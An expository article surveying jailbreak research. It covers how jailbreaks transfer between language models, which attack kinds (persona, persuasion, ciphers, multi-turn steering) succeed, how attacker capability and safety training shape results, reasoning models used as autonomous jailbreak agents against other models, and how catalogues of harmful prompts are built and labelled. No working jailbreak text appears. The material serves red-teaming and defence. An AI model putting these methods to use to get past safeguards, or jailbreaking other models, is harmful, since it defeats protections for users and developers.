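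The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the pattern strengthens with scale. That would fit the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models trained in different ways converge on similar representations as they improve. But the evidence here is thin, because only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

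Family relationships between models complicate the comparison. Two Llama models are likely to have similar representations, but they are also likely to share training data, including safety training data, and one may be a distilled version of the other. Any of these could make the same jailbreaks work on both. Angell acknowledged in the talk that similarity might be a proxy for something else. A listener argued that a Llama model just before its refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond completely differently to harmful requests. Angell accepted that such cases exist. Similarity on harmless prompts therefore can't fully explain why jailbreaks transfer, and it is most informative when both models have had refusal training, as all 20 models had.

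### Making two models more alike

To separate similarity from family history, the team took three pairs of models, each pair drawn from two different families. They trained the smaller model in each pair to imitate the larger one's answers to harmless questions while preserving the smaller model's own refusals of harmful requests. The larger model never received a harmful request during this training. Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. This means the two went from sharing about 44 in 100 neighbours to about 59. The other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. When the team repeated the training within the Llama family, similarity hardly changed, probably because those models were already so alike.

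Transfer from the smaller model to the larger one rose in all three pairs. The conference version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* treats this as evidence of causation rather than just correlation, and one published abstract of the paper says that raising similarity "causally increases transfer". Two tests lead to different conclusions about whether it does.

The first test used the fixed set of 10,329 prompts. The team picked out the prompts that were strong on the smaller model and averaged their success on the larger one. Neither the prompts nor the larger model changed, so the larger model's response to each prompt should have stayed the same. The average could rise only because different prompts now counted as strong on the smaller model. For example, if 100 prompts are strong on the smaller model and 30 of them work on the larger one, the transfer rate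 is 30%. If training then makes the smaller model refuse 40 of the prompts that the larger one also refuses, 60 strong prompts remain, and the rate rises to 50% even though the same 30 prompts work on the larger model.

A well-known persona jailbreak, which asks the model to play an amoral character, worked very well on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with an average strength near 0.9, but poorly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Angell reported that after the Qwen model learned to imitate the Llama model's harmless answers, it began to refuse this jailbreak. The imitation had passed on some of the Llama model's resistance. Angell presented this as a single interesting case and drew no general conclusion.

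Better prompt selection is still valuable to a tester. A small model that fails on the same prompts as the large one is a good screen, so the tester wastes fewer expensive queries on the real target. Hu and colleagues used two small models this way to choose 30 prompts out of 1,000. The same overlap in failures could let a small model serve as an alarm for a larger one.

The second test is better evidence that similarity helps an attacker. The team built new attacks on the smaller model before and after the imitation training, then tried both sets on the larger model. Attacks built after the training transferred better in every pair and at every level of strength. According to Angell, the gain was marginal for the smallest pair, close to half for the next, and greater still for the largest. Because these prompts were new, better selection from an old list can't explain the result.

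The two tests support what Zou and colleagues suspected about Vicuna and ChatGPT. An imitation of a model is more useful than an unrelated model for finding that model's weaknesses, even when the imitation was trained only on harmless answers. The evidence comes from three pairs of models, one training procedure and one kind of new attack, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both models in the pair with the largest gains were also larger than those in the other pairs, and nobody has yet varied the two sizes separately.

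In the earlier version, Angell and colleagues drew the broader conclusion that jailbreaks result from a deeper flaw in models' representations, not merely from safety training that covers too little. Their results fit that view but don't rule out the simpler explanation, because models that represent text in similar ways will tend to generalise from their safety training in similar ways and so leave the same gaps.

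### Which kinds of attack carry over

In the conference version, Angell and colleagues also report that persona-style jailbreaks, written in ordinary language, transfer far more often than jailbreaks that put the request into a cipher. They suggest that ordinary language exploits something the models share, while a cipher depends on the quirks of a particular model. Capability could explain part of the difference, because several of the 20 models were very small and may have been unable to decode the ciphers.

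A separate set of measurements shows the same contrast. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research published in May, built prompts with 13 attack methods on four source models and tried them on three others. They report the average transfer rate, which is the share of prompts that worked on the target, and the transfer ratio, which is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. Eight of the methods show the range:

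| Method | Kind of attack | Transfer rate | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Automated search guided by the model's output probabilities | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | Persuasion | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Harmful request inside an innocent-looking task | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker | Gradual steering over a conversation | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| PAIR | Repeated rewriting by an attacker model | 28.4% | 1.34 |
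| MultiJail | Translation into other languages | 19.2% | 0.95 |
| DrAttack | Splitting the request into parts | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| CipherChat | Ciphers | 3.7% | 0.14 |

Even the best method failed more often than it worked, and ciphers hardly transferred at all. The top method relies on an automated search, so the use of natural language doesn't fully explain the table's ranking.

Three of the 13 methods have a ratio above 1, meaning their prompts worked better on average on the target than on the source model they were written for. These are PAIR, DrAttack and Flip, a method that reorders text and has a ratio of 1.32. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source has stronger safeguards than the target. A prompt that fails on a strongly defended model may still work on a weakly defended one.

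The ratio can mislead when an attack rarely works on the source model. In the survey's main tests, DrAttack succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If prompts written for that model worked 10% of the time on a weaker one, the ratio would be 4, even though 90% of the prompts failed. DrAttack has the highest ratio of the 13 methods but one of the lower transfer rates.

Attacks therefore transfer more easily from strongly defended models to weakly defended ones, but testers who work with small models usually need the reverse. Two of the survey's four source models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, were large, and its targets were open-weight models with 3, 8 and 27 billion parameters. Only two of the 12 pairings tested attacks from a small model on a clearly larger one, so the 43% average is a poor estimate of how often an attack found on a small model will work on a leading one.

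Automatically found strings can also overfit, which means they exploit peculiarities of the source models they were developed on. This happened in the search by Zou and colleagues, where the strings first became better at breaking other models and then became worse, even as they fitted the source models more closely. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, found that attacks built on open models did not consistently work on companies' closed models, and they also blame overfitting to the source model's parameters. A tester who keeps only the prompts that score highest on the small model may keep some of the most overfitted ones. This qualifies the finding that stronger jailbreaks transfer better, which came mostly from a fixed set of strategies that nobody had tuned to the models under test.

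Whether an adversarial suffix transfers to another model depends on the request as well as the suffix. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) measured activity inside models and found that transfer depended strongly on how much the request alone activates the model's internal signal for refusal, and on how far the suffix pushes the model away from that signal. Similarity in meaning between prompts was only weakly related to transfer. A transfer rate measured on one set of requests may therefore not hold for another.

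Images are an exception to the general pattern. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* describes tests on more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. The researchers could tune an image to jailbreak a model they had access to, but found it extremely difficult to produce one that also worked on others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* offers an explanation. Different models receive text in much the same form, as a sequence of words and word fragments, but each model converts images into internal numbers in its own way. An attack image is therefore tuned to one model's internal representations, and it transfers only if another model's representations are similar. Angell and colleagues found the same dependence on representations for text.

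### Why prompts fail on a deployed service

A prompt that jailbreaks a bare open-weight model on a tester's own machine may fail on a commercial assistant for reasons that have little to do with how similar the two models are.

Because of filters, the same prompt can get different results from the same model, depending on how the tester reaches it. Zou and colleagues noticed that a filter in Claude's chat interface seemed to block some requests before they reached the model, while the API had no such filter.

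How much an input filter helps depends on the kind of attack. Xu and colleagues tested Llama Guard in front of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The filter stopped LLM-Adaptive completely, but it reduced PAP's success by only 36% and PAIR's not at all, presumably because PAP and PAIR prompts read like ordinary writing. LLM-Adaptive is thus among the easiest methods to filter, although it had the best transfer rate between unfiltered models. PAP, which relies on persuasion, had the second-best rate and is a greater danger to a filtered service than transfer rates alone suggest.

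Different safety training can also stop an attack from transferring. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on at least 91% of attempts against the older or less protected models in the survey, including GPT-3.5 and two models with more than 200 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. It succeeded on 5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on none against OpenAI's o1-mini or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Size doesn't explain these three models' resistance. Xu and colleagues credit newer training methods, such as teaching a model to reason about safety before it answers, along with extensive red-teaming. But a tester outside the company can't separate the effect of training from that of any filter the company runs, because both produce a refusal or an empty reply.

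The protection was also uneven. ActorBreaker still succeeded on 53% of attempts against o1-mini, and ReNeLLM on nearly 80% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All these models date from early 2025 or before. Safety training can differ even within one company, and the attacks that OpenAI's GPT-Red found did not always transfer between defending models.

A third reason is that people who hold a model's weights can do things that customers of a hosted service usually can't. They can write the opening of the model's answer themselves, retrain the model, or change its internal state while it runs. An attack that depends on any of these doesn't produce a prompt that someone could send to another model. Xu and colleagues exclude retraining and pre-written openings from their definition of a jailbreak attack because they want to measure weaknesses in the model's own behaviour. A catalogue that records only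 "success on an eight-billion-parameter model", and not what control the tester had, will make transfer look more likely than it is.

Companies that hold a model's weights also have extra defences. One method in the survey reads a model's internal state to recognise an attack before the model answers. On the Llama model, it reduced the success of 11 of the 13 attack methods by at least 97%, but it did much worse against the other two, ActorBreaker and MultiJail.

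All 20 models in the study by Angell and colleagues are open-weight, and none is newer than 2024. The study also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each word and are common among the largest systems. Closed models could plausibly follow the same pattern, since companies train them in broadly similar ways and Zou's strings worked on several of them, but nobody has shown this with the study's measurements.

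Outside researchers can measure how strong a jailbreak is on their own small model, but they can't calculate how similar that model is to a closed one, because the calculation requires the internal representations of both models and a closed service returns only text. The company that owns the closed model could compare it with any open-weight model in an afternoon. Outside researchers have to guess which open model resembles it most, then test the prompts on the service and risk losing their account.

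## What weaker attackers miss on stronger models

A tester who can afford the queries can run a small attacker model directly against the large target instead of relying on transfer. The results then depend on the attacker's skill. A weak attacker will find few ways past a strong model's safeguards, and the tester may mistake the short list of successes for evidence that the target is safe.

### More than 600 pairs of attacker and target

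*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the attacker's ability matters, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The 29 targets varied widely in size and ability. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, and the attack success rate was the share of requests for which at least one try worked. All four attack methods use a language model to write prompts as a human red-teamer would. They include PAP, the persuasion method, and TAP, a relative of PAIR that develops several versions of a prompt at once and drops the least promising.

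More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success also correlated with the attacker's scores in the social-science subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering fields from law to physics. This is only weak evidence that knowing more psychology makes a model a better attacker, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, though such a link is plausible for attacks that work by persuasion.

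The team also varied the judge and found only a small effect on success. A better judge probably can't make up for a weak attacker, though the judge's accuracy still matters for counting successes.

In a 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, an attacker with 7 billion parameters did about as well as one 40 times its size. This seems to contradict the findings above, but their target had no refusal training, so a better attacker had little resistance to overcome.

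### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues summarise the pattern with a quantity called the capability gap, which compares the benchmark scores of the two models. They use log-odds instead of the scores themselves. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, its odds are *a* / (1 − *a*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For an attacker with score *a* and a target with score *t*,

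gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)).

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. A rise in score from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the number of mistakes, and in log-odds it is nearly four times as large as a rise from 0.50 to 0.55. Simple subtraction would treat the two rises as equal.

The team then fitted a straight line to the log-odds of attack success. If *s* is the success rate over 25 tries,

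ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *k* × gap + *b*.

Suppose the attacker scores 0.60 and the target 0.85. Their log-odds are 0.41 and 1.73, a gap of about −1.33. Multiplying the gap by the slope *k*, which is 1.73, gives −2.30, and e^−2.30 is about 0.10. The attacker's odds of success are therefore about a tenth of those for an attacker as capable as the target.

The constant *b* sets the success rate when the two scores are equal. Panfilov and colleagues report it as −0.79, but the minus sign is doubtful. With *b* at −0.79, an attacker would have to score about 0.90 to succeed on half the requests against a target that scores 0.85, and much of the fall in success would occur while the attacker was still the more capable of the two. With *b* at +0.79, an attacker scoring 0.78 would succeed on half the requests. This fits better with the finding that success falls sharply once the target is ahead. The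 predictions for a target that scores 0.85 differ considerably:

| Attacker's score | Gap | Success if *b* is −0.79 | Success if *b* is +0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.75 | −0.64 | 13% | 42% |
| 0.60 | −1.33 | 4% | 18% |

On a test with 50 requests, the weakest of these attackers would succeed on about two or about nine, depending on the sign. An attacker as capable as the target would succeed on about 16 or 34. The absolute rates are uncertain, but the weaker attacker succeeds on far fewer requests with either sign.

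The first version of the study, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), described the relationship as a scaling law. The revised title uses the word "trends", which is fairer because the appendix has a separate fit for each target, and one line for all of them can only describe a typical case.

### What a weak attacker leaves out of a catalogue

If a tester builds a catalogue with the attacker that scores 0.60, the formula implies that it will find working attacks for between a seventh and a quarter as many requests as an attacker that matches the target. It will probably miss mostly the attacks that take more skill to write, such as a persuasive case built up over a long conversation, so the catalogue will under-represent what a stronger adversary would find.

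A short catalogue is hard to interpret, since either a strong target or a weak attacker could produce one. Running a more capable attacker on the same target and requests helps show which is responsible. If it finds many more attacks, the first attacker was the limitation. If it finds few, the target may be robust, though an even better attacker could still find more.

More tries can partly make up for a lack of skill. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth, 2025) found that success rose smoothly as attackers used more computing power, on undefended models and on models with adversarial training. In all the models studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did, although the results suggest that larger models with adversarial training might eventually give defenders the advantage. A catalogue also needs variety, and Tava's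 attackers became less varied as they became more successful. A weak attacker that makes thousands of extra tries may therefore mostly produce copies of what it already has.

An attack that a tester misses on a strong model can also do more damage than one missed on a weak model, because the strong model keeps more of its ability when jailbroken. Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that jailbreaks tended to make models less capable, which limited the harm. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of 28 jailbreaks on five leading models, in which the more capable models lost less ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using its extended reasoning mode, lost almost nothing on average on four of the five benchmarks.

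The gap also changes after a model's release, because the target's ability stays the same while new open-weight models become more capable, which makes them better attackers. An attacker too weak to find a particular jailbreak on release day may have a successor that finds it a year later. Panfilov and colleagues warn that better open models will therefore increase the risk to existing systems. A developer can respond by repeating the search with each new generation of attacker, even if the target hasn't changed.

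### When safety work matters more than ability

Some models are much harder to break than their benchmark scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues identify four early Llama models as outliers. Based on general ability alone, these models would have been among the easier targets. They were harder to break most likely because Meta put unusual effort into their refusal training.

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (December 2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reports that his team had worked with developers for two years and had broken every model it tested. He says researchers once hoped smarter models would understand a situation well enough to avoid giving harmful answers, but he has not yet seen evidence that this is the main source of improvement.

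Davies's data on this point come from a public competition that the institute ran with Grey Swan AI, in which people attacked models in many situations. He compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. More capable models resisted slightly better, but a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition data don't show what accounted for the rest.

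Davies also compares how long his team needed to find a universal jailbreak for different systems. One model took about 10 minutes, and another released six months later took more than seven hours. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. On a single model, finding a jailbreak for requests about biological misuse took roughly five hours, while finding one for other kinds of harmful request took about 10 minutes.

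The single-model comparison is the most informative because the model's general ability was the same in both cases and so can't explain a thirtyfold difference in time. Davies attributes the difference to companies' deliberate work on a narrow set of dangerous requests, including extra training and separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges. So a model can be strongly protected against the misuse its developer fears most and still be easy to break on everything else.

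Time is a rough measure, as Davies says. It depends on luck and on what the attackers already know, and his team used a public attack they had used before to break the model that took 10 minutes. He also doesn't say how many people worked on each system. But the difference between 10 minutes and seven hours would be substantial even if these estimates were far off.

Automated attackers also get very different results in tests on models of roughly similar ability. *RedTWIZ* (2025) cites older measurements in which PAP succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-4o and only 2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same measurements, PAIR succeeded 36% of the time on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 18.7% on one with 8 billion, although a more capable target should have been harder to attack. The smaller model may have been less able to follow the attack prompts, a problem that Huang and colleagues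 observed in other small models.

Newer models aren't always harder to break. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports how often individual TAP and PAP attempts succeeded, counting only those that at least four of five judges considered harmful. The rate was 2.72% on Claude Fable 5, 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. PAP was almost as effective as TAP on Fable 5.1 but much less effective on the other two. A tester who used only the method that worked best on Fable 5 would have missed much of what changed in Fable 5.1.

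### How both results can be true

Panfilov and colleagues found a strong relationship between ability and attack success, while Davies found a weak one, but they measured different things. The line in Panfilov and colleagues' study predicts how success against a given target changes as the attacker becomes more capable. The low R² in Davies's data concerns how resistance to human attackers varies between targets.

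The formula can represent safety work by giving each target its own value of *b*. Two targets might both score 0.85, with *b* at +0.79 for the first and −1.5 for the second because its developer did more safety work. An attacker that also scores 0.85 would succeed on 69% of requests against the first and 18% against the second. An attacker that scores 0.60 would succeed on 18% and 2%. The developer's safety work and the attacker's ability both make a large difference. These values are only an illustration, since a new filter could also change the slope.

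The two groups also tested different kinds of target. Panfilov and colleagues chose models across a wide range of ability, which makes the effect of ability easier to see. The models in a competition of this sort probably cover a narrower range. If nearly all of them are highly capable, small differences in ability will explain little, and differences in refusal training and filters will explain more. Similarly, height matters a great deal for basketball in the general population, but it predicts much less about who scores most among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

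The attackers also differed. A small attacker model may be unable to construct a good argument or keep track of a long conversation. Davies's team are specialists who can study a system, invent a method and return to it the next day. A target's general ability may hinder them much less than a well-designed filter does. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that people could eventually become ineffective attackers because their ability is fixed while models improve. That hadn't happened by December 2025, when Davies reported that his team had broken every system it tried.

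Finally, the success rate over 25 tries and the hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak measure different things. An automated attacker with 25 tries per request might score 0% both on a system that takes experts one hour to break and on one that takes them seven, although the second is considerably better protected. Recording only whether experts eventually succeed would also give the same result for every system Davies's team tested. Expert hours do distinguish these systems, but measuring them requires skilled people and would be expensive to repeat on hundreds of pairs.

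A catalogue built with a weak attacker is likely to miss many possible attacks on a target with strong safeguards, whether those safeguards come from general ability or targeted safety work. But a tester who estimates how many attacks are missing from benchmark scores alone will get it wrong for models that are unusually well or badly defended.

### Attackers that do better or worse than their scores

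The capability-gap formula is also a poor guide to the most a small model could achieve, because training a model specifically to attack might make up for part of the gap without raising its MMLU-Pro score. Panfilov and colleagues caution that a model trained this way could succeed more often than its general benchmark score suggests. OpenAI's GPT-Red is a strong example, and several of the small attackers described earlier also improved greatly with training.

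A model's willingness to attack matters too, because a model that refuses finds nothing, however high its benchmark score. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, reported experiments in 2025 that used general-purpose models as attackers. Against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 93% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 91%, compared with 98% for human red-teamers. The Sonnet result came from the October 2024 version. The June version strongly resisted helping to jailbreak other models, and GPT-4o did not work as an attacker with similar instructions.

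Large reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, can be effective attackers without further training. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four of them pursue 70 harmful requests against nine target models, in conversations of up to ten turns. Three models scored each reply for harm from 0 to 5, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets. The headline attack success rate of 97.14% (68 of 70 requests) counts a request as a success if at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the highest score.

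The results for individual attackers and targets vary much more. DeepSeek-R1 obtained the maximum harm score from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often failed because it revealed its plans to the target, and sometimes because it misunderstood its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A lack of knowledge had little to do with its failures.

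Claude 4 Sonnet gave a reply with the highest harm score on only two of the 70 requests, even though all four attackers tried each one. DeepSeek-V3 did so on 63 and Llama 3.1 70B on 23. The attackers were therefore far more successful against DeepSeek-V3, although it is newer and generally more capable than Llama 3.1 70B. This is another case in which a model's general ability is a poor guide to its resistance.

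The conversations clearly made harmful replies more likely. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the same 70 requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3, which had the most replies with the highest harm score, gave such replies to only three. The team argues that each new generation of reasoning models could weaken the safeguards of earlier ones. The results give this some support, though Claude 4 Sonnet's resistance suggests that developers can reduce the risk.

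A tester can address some of these differences between attackers by using several of them. DeepSeek-R1, the best single attacker, covered 63 of the 70 requests, and adding the other three attackers raised the total to 68. A catalogue built with DeepSeek-R1 alone would have left out those five additional requests.

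## How a catalogue of harmful queries is built and shared

An attacker model can fill a catalogue overnight, but only with the kinds of attack it is good at. People who build catalogues therefore add prompts from chat logs, hobbyist websites, competitions and user reports. All of these sources are skewed, and combining them helps only if the builder knows how each one is skewed.

### Where the prompts come from

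Chat logs come closest to showing what people really ask. AI companies rarely publish theirs, so researchers mostly use two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, from free chatbots whose users agreed to the release of their conversations. Nobody asked these users to attack the chatbots, so their harmful requests and jailbreaks are genuine. The logs over-represent people who try free research chatbots and under-represent those cautious enough to avoid them, probably including most serious criminals. The logs are also too long to read in full, so researchers start with the conversations that an automatic filter flagged and may never see a dangerous request written in polite technical language.

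Community sites have the opposite strength, because people post there to show off jailbreaks. Alex Albert, then a computer science student, started JailbreakChat in early 2023, and visitors posted prompts and voted on them. Voters favour exploits they can reuse with their own questions, so a site like this collects many universal jailbreaks, especially elaborate personas, but few jailbreaks for one particular request. A vote is also weak evidence that a jailbreak works, since it doesn't record which version of a model the voter tried or what the answer contained. Someone whose method is worth money, or who fears that the developer will fix it, has good reason not to post it.

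In a competition, the organiser chooses the harmful goals and the target models, so every success is clearly labelled. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 public challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 challenge, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and got past a model's safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of them, about one in four, succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each. Many of these successes are probably variations on a few favourite methods. Results were similarly uneven among the crowdworkers in the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues. Competitions over-represent persistent specialists and the goals that win prizes, and they omit harms the organiser didn't think of.

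Machine-generated attacks take the fewest resources to produce and cover whatever list of requests the tester supplies, but they are repetitive. Tava's attacker came to rely mostly on hypothetical framing, so a catalogue filled from that run would make fiction and thought experiments look like the main danger.

User reports come through feedback buttons and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. 0DIN, which runs a bounty for AI systems, receives hundreds of submissions a month. Bounties attract new and serious jailbreaks because those earn money, but they miss flaws outside their rules and reports from people who won't accept their conditions. Feedback buttons have no such restrictions, but they usually collect a complaint about one answer without the method that produced it.

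### How WildTeaming mined chat logs

*WildTeaming*, a project led from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built a catalogue of tactics from the two public chat logs. It used "tactic" to mean a single trick within a jailbreak, such as a persona or a false disclaimer, so one jailbreak can contain several.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) started with single-message conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt or the answer. Including flagged answers caught some harmful prompts that the filter had missed. The researchers then sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept it only if Llama Guard judged the new answer harmful. This step was meant to remove blunt requests with no jailbreak, which even light safety training was expected to stop. It left 16,854 prompts.

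Researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics. For every prompt in the set, GPT-4 then restated the plain request, marked the known tactics and proposed new ones, quoting the passage where each tactic appeared and explaining its choice. This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics, about six per prompt. Many mentions described the same tactic under different names, so the team converted the definitions into embeddings and grouped similar ones, which reduced the mentions to 5,688 clusters. Some of the tactics had not appeared in earlier research, such as putting a content warning before the harmful material or disguising it as humour.

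Filtering with a small model, Tulu2-7B, would have removed any prompt too complicated for it to follow, even one that worked on a larger model. The restriction to single messages also excluded every attack that builds up over a conversation, and Chang and colleagues later found that those attacks succeed far more often.

In the second half of the project, the team wrote new jailbreaks by picking several tactics at random and having an existing model, such as Mixtral, use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. One classifier discarded rewrites that went off topic, and another discarded those that had become too mild. On a small target model, the two classifiers together cut the average number of tries per success from 3.64 to 2.46 without changing the share of requests that eventually succeeded.

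The finished collection, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompt-response pairs intended as training data. The harmful prompts are either plain requests or jailbreak versions of them, and both kinds have harmless counterparts. The collection is synthetic, but the models that wrote the jailbreaks used tactics from real users.

### Cleaning and labelling

Removing duplicates works badly until someone has separated the exploits from the payloads. Song and colleagues found that embeddings mostly reflect a prompt's topic, so a program that compares whole prompts may keep 200 copies of one exploit because each contains a different payload, and delete different exploits because they contain the same payload.

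A reused exploit is fairly easy to separate from its payload. A long passage that recurs word for word in many prompts is probably the exploit, and the part that changes is the payload. When an attacker has made the request part of a story, the two can't be separated cleanly, so a person or a language model has to restate the request, as GPT-4 did for WildTeaming. The builder can then remove duplicates from the exploits and the payloads separately.

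The labels need the same separation, with one for the harm requested in the payload and another for the tactics used in the exploit. A prompt often combines several tactics, and researchers disagree about how to label it. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, reviewed 272 studies and gave each attack method every label that applied. Xu and colleagues, in their survey of jailbreaks, assigned each method to its dominant mechanism. If a prompt translates a request into Welsh and sets it inside a play, but the catalogue labels it only as "translation", anyone searching for fictional framing will miss it. With single labels, however, the tactics' shares add up to 100%, which makes two catalogues easier to compare. In either case, it helps to agree on the categories before collecting results, as MLCommons (2026), a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, did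 when designing its method for testing single-message jailbreaks.

An entry marked only "successful" is close to useless a year later. Hong and colleagues treat each result as dependent on the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge. When they rescored identical answers, the measured success rate changed with the description of the harmful behaviour they gave the judge. A catalogue should therefore record the exact version of the model, the date, any system message (the instructions a developer places before the conversation), the number of tries, and the material given to the judge. It should also include failures, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

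Later researchers can rescore an attack only if the catalogue keeps the model's answers. But a full, accurate answer to a question about a weapon is often more dangerous than the prompt that produced it. The catalogue's builders can store the answers separately with tighter access controls, though this makes the public part harder to check.

The last step is to add harmless look-alikes. Without them, a developer can't tell whether a filter recognises harm or just reacts to alarming words. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program is a look-alike for a plain harmful query. Jailbreaks need look-alikes too. In the earlier bookshop example, a harmless look-alike would be the customer's stage directions followed by a question about opening hours. A filter that blocks it is reacting to the stage directions rather than to harm. Ordinary benign prompts, such as requests for recipes,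 are still useful for estimating how often a filter interrupts normal users, but they are too easy to reveal this fault.

### A sample record

Here is an invented record with the dangerous text left out.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exploit | [blank] |
| Payload | [blank] |
| System message | None |
| Harm type | Fraud, impersonation of a bank |
| Tactics | Fictional framing, false claim of authority |
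| Origin | Public competition, written by a person |
| Date of test | 12 March 2026 |
| Model | Open-weight, 8 billion parameters, exact version noted |
| Tester's access | Text prompts only |
| Result for the payload alone | 0 harmful answers in 10 tries |
| Result for the full prompt | 4 harmful answers in 10 tries |
| Judge | Classifier, with every flagged answer checked by a person |
| Result on a larger model | 0 harmful answers in 10 tries, 14 March 2026 |
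| Harmless look-alike | Same exploit, question about opening a savings account, answered 10 times in 10 |
| Other records with this exploit | 62 |
| Who may see the blank fields | Approved researchers |

The small model refused the payload every time it was sent without the exploit, so the exploit caused the four failures. The larger model refused all ten times, but ten tries are too few to call it safe from this prompt. If the prompt had a 20% chance of working on each try, the model would still refuse ten times in a row about 11% of the time. According to the record, 62 other entries use the same exploit, so they are not 62 independent discoveries.

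### Why prompt counts overstate variety

Catalogues usually advertise the number of prompts they contain. That number is easy to inflate, because a builder can combine every exploit with every payload. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* includes counts that show how loosely the number of prompts and the number of tactics are connected. The team ran several existing collections through the same analysis as the chat logs:

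| Collection | Prompts | Mentions of tactics | Distinct clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 |
| TrustLLM, jailbreak templates | 1,400 | 4,531 | 280 |
| DAN, jailbreak templates | 666 | 4,378 | 510 |
| HH-RLHF, safety training data (sample) | 500 | 884 | 66 |
| PAIR, machine-generated | 400 | 1,854 | 162 |
| PAP, machine-generated | 398 | 1,564 | 118 |

TrustLLM has more than twice as many prompts as DAN but only about half as many clusters. DAN's prompts came from online communities such as JailbreakChat, where many people had invented their own wording. The machine-generated prompts also averaged fewer tactics each, with 4.6 for PAIR and 3.9 for PAP, compared with 6.3 in the chat logs.

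The 5,688 clusters from the chat logs and the 162 from PAIR aren't directly comparable, because a large collection will usually contain more clusters than a small one. The two chat logs had 2,526 and 3,903 clusters when counted separately, which implies that they shared only about 740. That is less overlap than two large logs should have if people draw on a common stock of tricks. Some of the clusters are probably the same tactic described in two ways that the embeddings failed to match. The count of "different" jailbreaks also depends heavily on how finely one divides them. Hong and colleagues' taxonomy has just 22 categories of attack at its most detailed level, including attacks that alter a model's weights.

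Even a correct count of exploits can mislead if a few of them dominate. Ecologists face the same problem with species, and one of their measures works here too. If *p*₁ is the share of prompts that use the first exploit, *p*₂ the share that use the second, and so on, then

effective number = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

When 50 exploits are equally common, the effective number is 50. If one famous persona instead accounts for half of the prompts and the other 49 exploits share the rest equally, the squares of the shares sum to about 0.255 and the effective number falls to 3.9. Even with 10,000 prompts, that catalogue is about as varied as one with four equally common exploits.

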